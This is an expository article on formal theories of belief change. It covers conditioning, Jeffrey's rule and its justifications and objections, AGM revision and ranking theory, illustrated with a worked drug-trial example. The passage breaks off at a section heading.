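# Degrees of Belief, Uncertain Evidence and Dynamic Doxastic Logic: Quantitative and Qualitative Theories of Belief Change

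## Belief, strength of belief and uncertain evidence

Belief revision, or belief change, is the study of how an agent should alter its beliefs when it receives new information. It has been a subject of its own since the mid-1980s, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), computer scientists' work on procedures for updating databases converged with philosophers' work on the requirements of rational belief change.

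The theories fall into two families. Quantitative theories attach a number to each sentence the agent might accept and compute new numbers from the old ones and the evidence. Qualitative theories start from yes-or-no beliefs and order the ways the world might be by plausibility, then use this ordering to determine which beliefs the agent keeps. Dynamic doxastic logics ("doxastic" comes from the Greek for opinion) are qualitative. Their languages contain operators for revision, so a single formula can state what an agent believes after revising its beliefs.

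Much real evidence is uncertain, such as a glimpse in bad light, a rumour or a trial with few patients. It should change an agent's opinion somewhat without being treated as settled fact. The two standard accounts of belief change, conditioning for probabilities and AGM revision for yes-or-no beliefs, have no direct way to handle such evidence.

### Worlds, propositions and attitudes

Both families build on possible worlds. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* uses worlds that settle only the features that matter in the context, though one can also picture a possible world as the complete history of an alternative reality. For someone who wonders who will be the next mayor of Vienna, the worlds must differ over who wins, but they need not specify whether the winner is left-handed. If only two yes-or-no questions are at issue,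 four worlds are enough.

A proposition is then the set of worlds in which it is true. "Not A" is the set of all the remaining worlds, "A and B" is the overlap of two sets, and A entails B when every A-world is also a B-world. Logically equivalent sentences correspond to the same set, so an agent who believes one of them automatically believes the other. This is an idealisation, since no actual person reasons that well. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended it by interpreting the set of beliefs as what the agent is committed to believing, which may go well beyond what it has thought through.

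An agent can believe a proposition, disbelieve it (that is, believe its negation) or suspend judgement about it. These attitudes are all-or-nothing, but belief also seems to come in strengths. The computer scientist James Delgrande, in *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence*, gives the example of a parked car. People who are asked where their car is will name the place where they left it, without adding "very probably". If pressed, they will admit a small chance that someone has stolen or towed it. They both believe outright that the car is there and believe it with a strength short of certainty, and it is not obvious which description a theory should take as basic. The degree of acceptance of a sentence is a number that records how strongly an agent accepts it.

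### Three scales of strength

The weakest way to represent strength of belief is with an order alone. A plausibility order ranks worlds from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds, and believes B conditional on A when B is true in all the most plausible worlds where A is true. An order doesn't represent how much more plausible one world is than another. For example, an agent may find it more plausible that tomorrow's temperature in Vienna will be between 70 and 75°F than between 75 and 80°F, and more plausible that it will be between 75 and 80°F than between 120 and 125°F. The second gap in plausibility is far larger than the first, but an order cannot record this, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* points out.

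Whole-number grades order worlds by how firmly the agent disbelieves them and also measure the distance between them. Each world gets a rank, with 0 for worlds the agent does not disbelieve and higher numbers for firmer disbelief. A proposition has the rank of its least disbelieved world. Some numbers may go unused, which leaves gaps between ranks. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn based ranking theory on these grades.

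Probabilities are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all the worlds sum to 1. The probability of a proposition is the sum of the probabilities of its worlds. Therefore, many moderately probable worlds can together outweigh the most probable one, whereas a proposition's rank depends only on its most plausible world.

Van Ditmarsch, Hill and Majer (2009) group the scales differently in *Logic of change, change of logic*. They separate cardinal models, which make meaningful use of real numbers, from ordinal ones, and they count ranks as ordinal because ranks are natural numbers. That classification can be misleading for belief change. Ranks of 0, 1, 2 and 3 order four worlds in the same way as ranks of 0, 1, 2 and 9, but in ranking theory the two assignments describe different states of belief.

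A small example about an agent's opinions of a drug shows the scales side by side. Let p be "the drug works" and q be "the earlier trial, which found no effect, was properly run". The agent starts with the following opinions.

| World | Probability | Place in the plausibility order | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| not-p and q | 0.56 | first | 0 |
| not-p and not-q | 0.24 | second | 1 |
| p and not-q | 0.12 | third | 2 |
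| p and q | 0.08 | last | 3 |

The probability of p is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, and the probability of q is 0.56 + 0.08 = 0.64. p and q are dependent. The probability that the drug works is 0.08/0.64 = 0.125 if the earlier trial was sound, and 0.12/0.36 = 1/3 if it was botched. The second probability should be higher, since a null result from a bad trial is poor evidence against a drug.

The order gives a similar picture in yes-or-no terms. The agent believes not-p and q, because both hold in the top world. It also believes that if the drug does work, the earlier trial was botched, because the better of the two p-worlds is a not-q world. The ranks give the same beliefs, with p at rank 2 and not-q at rank 1. But the ranks rise in equal steps, while the probabilities fall by factors of about 2.3, 2 and 1.5 going down the table, so the ranks do not simply restate the probabilities.

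### Hard and soft information

Evidence, like belief, varies in strength. In *Dynamic logic for belief revision*, the logician Johan van Benthem (2004) uses a card game to distinguish hard information from soft. A player sees the ace of spades played and knows that nobody holds it any more. This is hard information because it rules out every world in which someone still has the ace. Then the player sees an opponent smile. The smile makes it more likely that the opponent holds a trump, but an opponent without one might smile too. The smile is soft information because it makes some worlds more credible without ruling any out.

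Whether evidence counts as hard here depends on how the agent treats it, not on whether it is philosophically certain. Someone might have swapped the king of hearts for Bill Clinton's visiting card, but van Benthem dismisses this worry as morbid and not much use for understanding how information normally flows. He adds that softness may lie in the response instead of the signal, since two people can respond differently to the same announcement. A theory that takes soft information as its input therefore has to specify where the softness comes from.

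In the drug example, suppose that a small, noisy new trial gives a result that favours p. This is soft information, so all four worlds remain possible. Later, an audit of the earlier trial establishes q for certain, and this hard information rules out the two not-q worlds.

### Conditioning

The standard way to change probabilities is conditioning. When an agent becomes certain of E, its new probability for any proposition A is its old probability for A given E:

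P_new(A) = P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than 0.

The agent removes the worlds in which E is false and scales up the probabilities of the remaining worlds so that they sum to 1 again, which keeps the ratios among them the same. If the audit were the only evidence, the probabilities of the two q-worlds would rise from 0.56 and 0.08 to 0.875 and 0.125, still seven to one, and the probability that the drug works would drop from 0.20 to 0.125.

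The formula covers only evidence of which the agent becomes certain, so it does not suit the new trial. Conditioning on p would raise its probability from 0.20 to 1 on the evidence of a few patients. This error would also be permanent, because the formula can only delete worlds or rescale their probabilities. A world at probability 0 stays at 0 however often the agent conditions afterwards. An agent that has conditioned on a sentence cannot even apply the formula to its negation, which now has probability 0, because that would mean dividing by zero. After the audit, p would still have probability 1, even though the audit counts against it. Van Benthem finds the same defect in the logic of hard announcements, where no later announcement can restore a deleted world.

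One solution is to condition on something the agent is certain of. An agent that doubts the drug works can still be certain that the trial reported a favourable result. Delgrande treats an unreliable sensor this way, distinguishing the fact that a light is on from the observation that it is on. Repeated positive observations steadily raise the agent's confidence in the fact. The method is sound where it applies, but the agent must have a probability for such a report in each world before the report comes in. For a glimpse or a smile, there may also be no sentence that captures exactly what the agent saw. Jeffrey's rule, proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, avoids the need for these probabilities by taking a new probability for p itself as the input.

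### AGM revision

The standard theory of yes-or-no belief, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who introduced it in *On the logic of theory change*. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains all its logical consequences. Revision takes such a set and a new sentence A and returns a new set. If A is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent simply adds it. If A contradicts them, the agent must also give up some old beliefs, and logic alone does not determine which.

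Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision I*, illustrates this with Sophia, who believes that it will rain on Tuesday, that Wednesday will be sunny, and that weather forecasts are always reliable. She then learns that the forecast is for rain on both days. Giving up either her belief about Wednesday or her belief that forecasts are reliable would restore consistency, so logic alone does not determine which should go. In Huber's example, she gives up the belief about Wednesday because she holds the belief about forecasts more firmly.

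AGM therefore does not prescribe one revision. It lays down eight postulates that every rational revision must satisfy, and in plain words they come to this:

- Success: after revising by A, the agent believes A.
- Consistency: the new beliefs are consistent, unless A is itself a contradiction.
- Minimal change: if A is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent adds A, draws the consequences, and gives up nothing. Likewise, revising by "A and B" has the same result as revising by A and then adding B, so long as B is compatible with what the agent believes after the first step.

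The remaining requirements are housekeeping. The new set must again contain its own consequences, and logically equivalent inputs must lead to the same result.

A theorem connects these postulates with the plausibility order. When there are finitely many worlds, a way of revising satisfies all eight postulates exactly when the worlds can be ordered by plausibility so that (i) the most plausible worlds are those compatible with the agent's current beliefs, and (ii) after revision by any consistent A, the agent believes just what is true in all the most plausible A-worlds. Delgrande credits this version to Katsuno and Mendelzon. Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, had already obtained a similar result using nested spheres of worlds around the agent's current beliefs. His proof that revision by spheres satisfies the postulates contained an error, and *On An Error In Grove's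 Proof* gives two ways to repair it.

An order is enough because the chosen worlds are all A-worlds, which secures success, and there is at least one of them, which secures consistency. If A is compatible with the old beliefs, some of the top worlds are A-worlds. These are then the best A-worlds, and every old belief is true in them. One can also recover the order from the agent's revisions. To compare two worlds that the agent currently disbelieves, one can revise by a sentence true only in those two worlds and check which of them the new beliefs leave open. If both remain open, they are equally plausible.

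In the drug example, revision by p selects the better p-world, where p is true and q is false. The agent comes to believe that the drug works and, in the same step, gives up its belief that the earlier trial was sound. Revision by q at the outset changes nothing, since the agent already believed q. Conditioning on q lowered the probability of p from 0.20 to 0.125, but a yes-or-no belief in not-p cannot represent this change.

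AGM also has difficulty with the noisy trial, for a different reason. An agent that has accepted p can later give it up, which conditioning never permits. But the input is a sentence with no indication of how strong the evidence for it was, so the agent must either accept p outright, as the success postulate requires, or not revise by p at all. *Logic of Belief Revision* describes success as the most controversial of the basic postulates. Some revised theories let an agent reject an input, but rejecting the trial's result would lose whatever evidence it contained.

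The audit also exposes a gap in AGM. As Huber explains, AGM starts from a set of beliefs and an ordering, but revision produces only a new set of beliefs, without a new ordering. Suppose the agent has revised by p and now believes p and not-q. If the audit then contradicts not-q, the agent must choose among the q-worlds without an ordering. The postulates permit it to keep believing p, return to not-p, or suspend judgement about p. According to *Ranking Theory*, Spohn devised his grades to fix a problem in AGM. Dynamic doxastic logics address this gap with operators that turn the old ordering into a new one.

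Jeffrey's rule is the oldest of these proposals; his book *The Logic of Decision* first came out in 1965. The AGM paper appeared in 1985, and Grove's theorem and Spohn's first paper on ranks in 1988. Krister Segerberg was developing dynamic doxastic logic by 1995, and Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl published postulates for repeated revision in 1997. The journal heading of Van Benthem's paper gives the year as 2004, but later authors cite it as 2007.

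### The question

What should the agent believe about p after the small trial, and what should it believe once the audit has established q? An agent that ignores the new trial ends with a probability of 0.125 that the drug works, and one that takes the trial as proof ends with 1. Neither seems right, because the new trial is some evidence for the drug and the audit makes the earlier trial count against it again. The final opinion depends on how much the new trial should change the agent's belief about the drug, and on whether it also changes the agent's view of the earlier trial. It is also unclear whether the agent should reach the same final opinion if the audit comes first.

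## Jeffrey's rule: belief as probability

An agent can update by conditioning only if the evidence makes her certain of some sentence. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey argues that very often there is no such sentence. He borrows an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener about to hear a recording of a Shakespeare reading knows only that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and gives each a probability of about 0.5. As soon as the voice starts, the listener is pretty sure that it is Gielgud, with a probability of perhaps 0.9. Definite features of the sound justify the change, but the listener cannot put them into a sentence. The right sentence would be immensely long, and the listener would not recognise it if somebody else produced it. Jeffrey thinks that we recognise faces, handwriting and familiar foods in much the same way.

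According to Jeffrey, conditioning on the conjunction of everything that has newly become certain is usually inadequate, because that conjunction leaves out too much. The listener may now be certain that the reader has a light voice and speaks quickly, yet given only those facts, the probability that the reader is Gielgud could be far from 0.9.

Another reply is to build the sounds into the possible worlds. In *Belief revision generalized*, Dietrich, List and Bradley (2010) consider Kotaro, a Japanese academic who has applied for a job in Britain. The head of department telephones him, but Kotaro can barely follow his thick Irish accent and ends the call thinking only that an offer is somewhat likelier than before. Treating this as conditioning would require Kotaro to have prior probabilities for every sound he might have heard, including accents he had never imagined. Dietrich, List and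 Bradley accept that such a model can be useful, but object that it credits Kotaro with opinions he does not have.

### The rule and its condition

Jeffrey's rule takes as its input a new probability for a sentence E. If experience moves the probability of E to x, the new probability of any proposition A is

P_new(A) = x · P(A | E) + (1 − x) · P(A | not-E).

The agent works out what it would think of A if E were true and if E were false, using its old probabilities, and averages the two answers with the new weights. The general form replaces E and not-E with a partition, which is a set of propositions E₁, …, Eₙ (the cells) of which exactly one is true in each world. If experience gives the cells new probabilities x₁, …, xₙ that sum to 1, then

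P_new(A) = x₁ · P(A | E₁) + … + xₙ · P(A | Eₙ).

A cell that had probability 0 must stay at 0, because the old probabilities conditional on that cell are undefined. Suppose a forecast leads an agent to give rain a probability of 1/2, snow 1/3 and dry weather 1/6. If the agent's probability of a late train is 0.2 given rain, 0.6 given snow and 0.1 given dry weather, its new overall probability of a late train is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.017, or about 0.32.

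Ordinary conditioning is the case of Jeffrey's rule in which one cell gets probability 1. When x = 1, the second term of the two-cell formula vanishes, leaving P_new(A) = P(A | E). Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probability of every world in Eᵢ by the same factor, xᵢ/P(Eᵢ), so conditioning multiplies the probability of every world outside E by 0. If x is strictly between 0 and 1, no world's probability falls to 0, and later evidence can reverse the change. Like conditioning, however, Jeffrey's rule cannot raise the probability of a world that is already at 0.

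The rule is correct only under a condition that Jeffrey calls rigidity: for every proposition A and every cell Eᵢ,

P_new(A | Eᵢ) = P(A | Eᵢ).

The experience may change how probable each cell is, but not how probable the agent considers anything else given a particular cell. Jeffrey's rule follows from this rigidity. By the law of total probability, P_new(A) is the sum of P_new(Eᵢ) · P_new(A | Eᵢ) over the cells. Experience has fixed P_new(Eᵢ) at xᵢ, and rigidity lets the agent replace P_new(A | Eᵢ) with the old P(A | Eᵢ). Conversely, an agent that follows the rule gives "A and Eᵢ" the probability xᵢ · P(A | Eᵢ), and dividing by xᵢ gives back rigidity wherever xᵢ is above 0. The rule and rigidity are therefore equivalent.

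He illustrates rigidity with the hypothesis that the reader on the record, whoever he is, loved the actress Vivien Leigh. Suppose the listener gives this a probability of 0.95 if the reader is Olivier and 0.10 if he is Gielgud. Hearing the voice changes neither of these conditional probabilities. The probability of the hypothesis therefore falls from 0.525 to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.185 only because the listener now thinks the reader is more likely to be Gielgud.

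Jeffrey does not claim that an agent should always use his rule, or always condition. Becoming certain of E is not enough to justify conditioning on E, because the experience might also have changed the agent's probabilities conditional on E. He also points out that rigidity holds trivially if there are finitely many worlds and each is its own cell. But the agent must then assign a new probability to every world directly, which leaves nothing for the rule to determine. The rule is useful only with coarser cells, where rigidity is a substantive assumption about the evidence.

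### The small trial and the audit

In the drug example, suppose the small trial raises the probability of p, that the drug works, from 0.20 to 0.70. The cells are p and not-p, so the agent multiplies the probabilities of both p-worlds by 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 and those of both not-p worlds by 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. When the audit then establishes q, that the earlier trial was sound, the agent conditions on q in the ordinary way.

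| World | Before | Factor | After the trial | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not-p and q | 0.56 | 0.375 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| not-p and not-q | 0.24 | 0.375 | 0.09 | 0 |
| p and not-q | 0.12 | 3.5 | 0.42 | 0 |
| p and q | 0.08 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The new trial lowers the probability of q from 0.64 to 0.28 + 0.21 = 0.49, although the agent has learned nothing directly about how the earlier trial was run. The probability falls because q has probability 0.4 if the drug works and 0.7 if it does not, and the new trial makes it more probable that the drug works. After the audit, the probability of p is 0.28/0.49, or about 0.57. That is below the 0.70 it had before the audit but well above the 0.125 it would have if the agent had ignored the new trial.

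Rigidity keeps the probabilities of q given p and given not-p fixed at 0.4 and 0.7. The probability of p given q can change, and here it rises from 0.125 to 0.57. Rigidity is a reasonable assumption here as long as the new patients provide evidence about the earlier trial only through the drug's effectiveness. If the same team ran both trials and the new report contained many arithmetical mistakes, the agent should probably think worse of the earlier trial whether or not the drug works, and the two-cell update would be wrong.

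Dietrich and colleagues work through a hiring decision with the same structure. Ann thinks Bob is as likely to be competent as not, and that competence and work experience go together. She gives "competent and experienced" and "neither" probability 0.4 each, and the two mixed cases 0.1 each. Hiring him is worth 5 to her if he is competent and −5 if he is not. She writes to ask whether he has experience, intending to hire him if he does, since her probability that he is competent would then be 0.8. His reply is in unexpectedly poor English, which lowers her probability that he is competent from 1/2 to 1/8 before she has read his answer. He answers that he has experience. Jeffrey's rule followed by conditioning on this answer gives a probability of 4/11 that he is competent, so she turns him down.

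Neither example shows where the new probability comes from. The 0.70 is an input, and the rule only adjusts the agent's other opinions to fit it. Whether the order of the trial and the audit matters depends on whether the trial fixes a new probability for p or a factor by which the odds of p change.

### Is it the smallest change?

A popular defence of the rule is that it changes the agent's probabilities as little as the input allows. The usual measure of change is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a new function Q and an old one P it is

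D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(w) · log(Q(w)/P(w)), summed over the worlds w.

It is 0 when the two functions agree and positive otherwise. For a partition, it splits into two parts:

D(P_new ‖ P) = Σ xᵢ · log(xᵢ/P(Eᵢ)) + Σ xᵢ · D(P_new(· | Eᵢ) ‖ P(· | Eᵢ)).

The agent cannot change the first sum, which depends only on the input. The second is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the agent keeps its old probabilities conditional on each cell to which it gives positive probability. Therefore, only Jeffrey's rule achieves the minimum, which is 0.583 in the drug example with natural logarithms. An appendix to *Tomographic Limits of the Petz Recovery Map* (2026), a quantum information paper, derives Jeffrey's update by the same step.

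The result depends on the distance measure. Dietrich and colleagues list two other distances under which earlier authors, including Diaconis and Zabell in 1982, characterised the rule. One is variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any proposition. In the drug example this is 0.50 for Jeffrey's rule, but it is the same for every other way of reaching 0.70 that doesn't lower the probability of any p-world or raise that of any not-p world, so it cannot single out Jeffrey's answer. Relative entropy does single it out, but it is not symmetric, and minimising it with its two arguments swapped gives a different rule for some other kinds of input.

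Jeffrey thought that these results do not justify his rule. He argues that we already knew the rule is right exactly when rigidity holds, so the theorems instead show that relative entropy and its relatives are adequate notions of closeness. He valued the theorems as a guide to cases where no useful partition satisfies rigidity. His view seems correct, because an agent whose evidence has changed its probabilities conditional on p gains nothing from learning that keeping them fixed would have been a smaller change.

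Computer scientists have more recently proved a different result about divergence, this time between an agent's predictions and its data. In their setting, the probability of each observation given each hidden state is known. The agent uses Bayes's theorem to calculate the probabilities of the states given each observation, then averages these probabilities, weighted by the observed frequencies. *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (2021) proves that this form of Jeffrey's update reduces the divergence between the observed and predicted frequencies, while Judea Pearl's rival update may not. *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2025) gives a simpler proof that Jeffrey's update never increases this divergence.

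Suppose a test is positive for 90% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people, and that 74% of a large group test positive. An agent that initially assumes half the group is infected predicts 50% positives. One update moves its estimate of the infected share to 69% and its prediction to 65% positives. If it repeats the update on the same data, the estimate approaches 80%, the share that would produce exactly 74% positives. *Tomographic Limits of the Petz Recovery Map* describes this repetition as a series of projections between two convex sets of distributions, and as an instance of a standard algorithm for finding the distribution that makes the data most probable. The estimate would also approach 80% if it started at 10%, so repeated updating removes the influence of the agent's earlier opinion, and it uses the same evidence many times. This is a sensible way to fit a model, but it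 seems a poor defence of a rule for changing one's beliefs once.

*Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) comes closer to a justification. It starts with ordinary conditioning on a tally of K observations, which gives a distribution over samples of K hidden states. Jeffrey's update is the distribution for a single state whose samples of size K come closest to that result in relative entropy. On this reading, the new weights are observed frequencies. That suits a group of patients but not p, because the drug either works or does not, so 0.70 is not a frequency.

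### One pair of axioms for both rules

Dietrich and colleagues use two axioms instead of a distance. They represent an input as the set of all probability functions compatible with it. Learning E for certain corresponds to the set of functions with P(E) = 1, and the result of the small trial corresponds to the set with P(p) = 0.70. The first axiom, responsiveness, requires the agent's new probability function to belong to this set. The second, conservativeness, requires the agent to keep any conditional probability on which the input is "silent".

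Whether a rule can satisfy both axioms depends on how silence is defined. On the obvious definition, an input is silent on a conditional probability if it leaves every value from 0 to 1 open. Dietrich and his co-authors prove that, with this definition, no rule can satisfy both axioms for all of Jeffrey's inputs once there are three or more worlds. In the drug example, fixing the probability of p at 0.70 leaves every value open for the probabilities of q, q given p and q given not-p. The agent would therefore have to keep all three at their old values of 0.64, 0.4 and 0.7. But the two conditional probabilities now give q a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49, which contradicts 0.64.

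Their solution is to call an input silent on a part of the agent's opinion only if that part can still take any value once all the other parts are fixed compatibly with the input. The trial is then still silent on q given p, but no longer on q itself. For instance, if p has probability 0.6 given q and 0.9 given not-q, q must have probability 2/3 for p to have probability 0.70. Under this definition, conditioning is the only rule that satisfies both axioms for certain evidence, and Jeffrey's rule is the only one that does so for new probabilities over a partition.

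Dietrich and his co-authors describe conservativeness as a unified alternative to earlier rigidity axioms, and sceptics may object that it is rigidity under another name. But the definition of silence does not mention partitions or any particular rule, and the same axioms also single out rules for other inputs, such as new conditional probabilities. The theorem works best as an argument against someone who accepts conditioning as principled but regards Jeffrey's rule as an ad hoc extension. It does not help us decide whether an experience supplied only a new probability for p.

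### Accuracy and a rival rule

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, start from the norm that an agent should get as close to the truth as it can, and arrive at a different rule. If w is the actual world, they measure the agent's inaccuracy as the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for w and 0 for every other world. When evidence fixes new probabilities for the cells of a partition, the agent should choose, from the probability functions that meet this constraint, the one with the lowest expected inaccuracy according to the agent's old probabilities.

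The function that meets this demand changes probabilities by addition instead of multiplication. The agent raises or lowers the probability of every world in a cell by the same amount until the cell has its new probability. If this would push a world's probability below 0, the agent sets it to 0 and subtracts the rest from the other worlds in the cell.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew's example is a figure in the distance who is Paul, Jeff or Taj, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Paul and Jeff are men and Taj is a woman. A better look lowers the probability that the figure is male from 5/6 to 1/2. Jeffrey's rule gives 1/5, 3/10 and 1/2, which leaves Jeff one and a half times as probable as Paul. The additive rule gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which makes him twice as probable. Expected inaccuracy is 39/50 = 0.780 under Jeffrey's rule and 7/9, or about 0.778, under the additive rule. (The article prints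 35/54 for the second figure, but its own sum comes to 7/9.)

Under the additive rule, the small trial raises the p-worlds by 0.25 each, to 0.37 and 0.33. The not-p worlds must fall from a total of 0.80 to 0.30. The smaller one has only 0.24 to lose, so it drops to 0 and the other ends at 0.30. A small, noisy trial has thus ruled out the possibility that the drug is useless and the earlier trial was botched, although nothing about the result suggests this. After the audit, the probability of p is 0.33/0.63, or about 0.52.

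Conditioning is not a special case of the additive rule either. Suppose that the audit comes first and raises the probability of q only to 0.99. The additive rule then raises the probability of "p and q" to 0.255 and reduces that of "p and not-q" to 0, so p rises from 0.20 to 0.255 on evidence that counts against the drug. If the audit instead makes q certain, the agent conditions and p falls to 0.125. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.127 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. Leitgeb and Pettigrew defend a gap of this kind on the ground that certainty removes worlds from consideration, while a constraint on probabilities keeps them all, however close to 1 it comes. This explains how the discontinuity arises in their theory, but it is still hard to accept that p should rise when the audit raises q to 0.99 and fall when it raises q to 1.

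They count it as an advantage that their rule, unlike Jeffrey's, can raise a probability from 0, but they do not conclude that Jeffrey was wrong. If the agent adds rigidity to its constraints, Jeffrey's rule is the only one that remains. They think their theory gives no grounds for deciding whether to add rigidity. In both the trial and the sighting of the distant figure, the evidence bears only on which cell is true. This is a good reason to keep the ratios between the probabilities of worlds within a cell fixed, though accuracy alone does not supply that reason.

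### When later evidence undermines the observation

Every defence of the rule so far relies on rigidity or something close to it. Jonathan Weisberg argues that rigidity fails in ordinary perception, because almost any observation can later turn out to be unreliable. Miller (2016) illustrates the problem with an example in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*. On the way home, Miller is unsure whether his daughter's new bicycle is green and whether a colleague was joking about having put a colour-distorting drug in his coffee. The two questions are unrelated. Then he sees the bicycle, and it looks green. Now, learning that the coffee was spiked should make him less confident that the bicycle is green.

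Jeffrey's rule cannot produce this new connection if the cells are "green" and "not green". Let S be "the coffee was spiked". Since S is initially independent of the colour, P(S | green) and P(S | not green) both equal P(S). Rigidity keeps both fixed, so they are equal after the update too, and S is still independent of the colour.

Suppose that all four combinations start at 0.25 and that seeing the bicycle raises the probability of green to 0.70. The rule gives 0.35 to each of the green combinations and 0.15 to each of the others. If Miller then learns that the coffee was spiked, the probability of green stays at 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. It should return to 0.50, because the drug makes colour vision worthless and so what he saw is no evidence of the bicycle's colour.

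The same thing can happen with the small trial. If the agent later hears that someone mixed up the patients' records, an update on p and not-p alone leaves the agent's degree of belief about the drug at 0.70, provided that a mix-up was initially independent of p.

One answer, which follows Jeffrey's own position, is that his rule applies only where rigidity holds. This protects the rule but greatly restricts its use, since nearly all perception can be undermined. Miller prefers to keep the rule and change the partition, which Jeffrey had described how to do. When experience directly changes the probabilities of several sentences, the cells of the partition are all the combinations of those sentences and their negations. The probabilities of the individual sentences do not determine the probabilities of these combinations. If a glimpse of a ball makes "red" 0.7 and "spherical" 0.9, the probability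 of both can be anything from 0.6 to 0.7, and the probability of red given spherical anything from 2/3 to 7/9. The input can therefore introduce a new dependence between the sentences.

For the bicycle, the experience can set the four combinations as follows.

| Combination | Before | Update on colour only | Update on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| spiked and green | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| spiked and not green | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
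| not spiked and green | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| not spiked and not green | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Green has probability 0.70 in both updates, and "spiked" stays at 0.50. But in the last column, learning that the coffee was spiked returns green to 0.50, and learning that it was not raises green to 0.90. Rigidity holds with respect to the four cells, and the update no longer makes green and "spiked" independent, which was the unwanted result.

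Weisberg anticipated this reply and concedes that it gives the right results. But he objects that the partition would have to include every possible underminer, and there are a great many. He also objects that whoever arrived at the four numbers has already combined the experience with background beliefs about vision, which is what the update rule was supposed to do. Miller answers that no form of conditioning has ever done this. Some step outside the rule must always turn an experience into an input, because an experience is not a proposition with a probability.

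Miller is right about this, but it still matters how much the agent has to settle without the rule. In the bicycle example the four cells are all the worlds, and Jeffrey admitted that in this case the agent is starting again from scratch. Adding underminers protects the agent from mistakes but leaves less for the rule to determine. A reasonable compromise is to include the underminers that the agent has some reason to take seriously. A trialist who suspects a mix-up of records should have a cell for it, but this is only possible if the trialist has thought of it.

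Others have tried to avoid the choice. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) argues that Weisberg assumes rigidity for every probability in the example, although an update aimed at one proposition requires much less. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, accepts Weisberg's objection. What an experience teaches depends on background theories, such as a theory of the lighting, so he proposes a "holistic" rule that takes this dependence into account and has conditioning as a special case. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* replies that the holistic rule is itself rigid and is a special case of Jeffrey's.

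Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, gives up rigidity even when the evidence is certain. An agent that learns E may at the same time change its view of what makes E true, and his "active conditioning" lets it adjust both opinions. In the drug example, an agent might become certain that the new patients recovered and also come to think it more likely that the drug caused their recovery than that they would have recovered anyway. Jeffrey's rule could also represent this change if the worlds were fine enough to distinguish the causes, but again more of the answer would be in the input.

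### Whether people follow the rule

Psychologists have tested whether people's reasoning satisfies rigidity, which they call "invariance". Zhao and Osherson (2010), in *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*, used Jeffrey's best-known example, in which someone inspects a cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident of its colour without becoming certain. Participants in their first experiment estimated probabilities for the events in this story. The second experiment used two further scenarios, one in which invariance seems justified and one in which it does not. Zhao and Osherson report "rough conformity" to the rule. However, an earlier commentary, *Uncertain premises and Jeffrey's rule* (2009), presented evidence that the rule does not account for people's probability judgements.

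A later series of experiments suggests why such tests are hard to interpret. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) compared Princeton undergraduates who learned that B was true with others who only supposed it. In the first experiment, 40 students saw decks of 20 cards, each card showing a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square. A student drew a card without seeing it. Half of the students were then shown one feature of the card and estimated the probability of the other. The rest estimated the same probability on the supposition that the card had the first feature. The average estimates were almost identical, at 0.50 and 0.49, but students who saw the feature missed the true proportion in the deck by 0.09 on average, while those who supposed it missed by 0.16. A second experiment with 40 new students and different decks gave errors of 0.13 and 0.21.

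The third experiment, with 60 students, asked about Bill Clinton's results in swing states in the 1992 presidential election. Students who learned from a website how Clinton had done in one state gave an average probability of 0.64 to the same outcome in another state. Those who only supposed the first result gave 0.53. A control group that heard nothing about the first state gave 0.51, so supposing had hardly any effect.

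These experiments concern evidence that people take as certain, so they test conditioning and not the general form of Jeffrey's rule. They still matter for the rule, because testing rigidity requires finding out a person's conditional probabilities before the evidence arrives, and the natural way to do this is to ask the person to suppose something. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the supposing group may have been unable to imagine what really believing B would be like. If so, answers given before and after the evidence could differ because people failed to foresee their own reactions, and the difference would not prove that the evidence had changed anyone's conditional opinions.

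## Ranking theory: belief with whole-number grades

In the drug example, Jeffrey's rule gives a final probability of 0.57 that the drug works, but this does not determine whether the agent believes that it works. In *A Survey of Ranking Theory*, Spohn (2009) rejects two ways of defining belief in terms of probability. If believing A meant giving A a probability above some high threshold, an agent could believe A and believe B without believing "A and B", whose probability may fall below the threshold. If it meant giving A probability 1, no rule of probabilistic change would let the agent give up a belief, and the agent should be willing to bet its life on each of its beliefs. Spohn wants a separate theory of belief because beliefs can be true or false, while a probability of 0.57 can be reasonable or well informed but not true.

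AGM revision does deal with belief in this sense, but it leaves the agent without an ordering for its next revision. In *Ranks AGM Style*, Spohn says that belief revision theory does not deserve its name until it solves this problem. He proposes solving it with ranks, which also give belief the degrees that AGM lacks.

### Why an order of worlds is not enough

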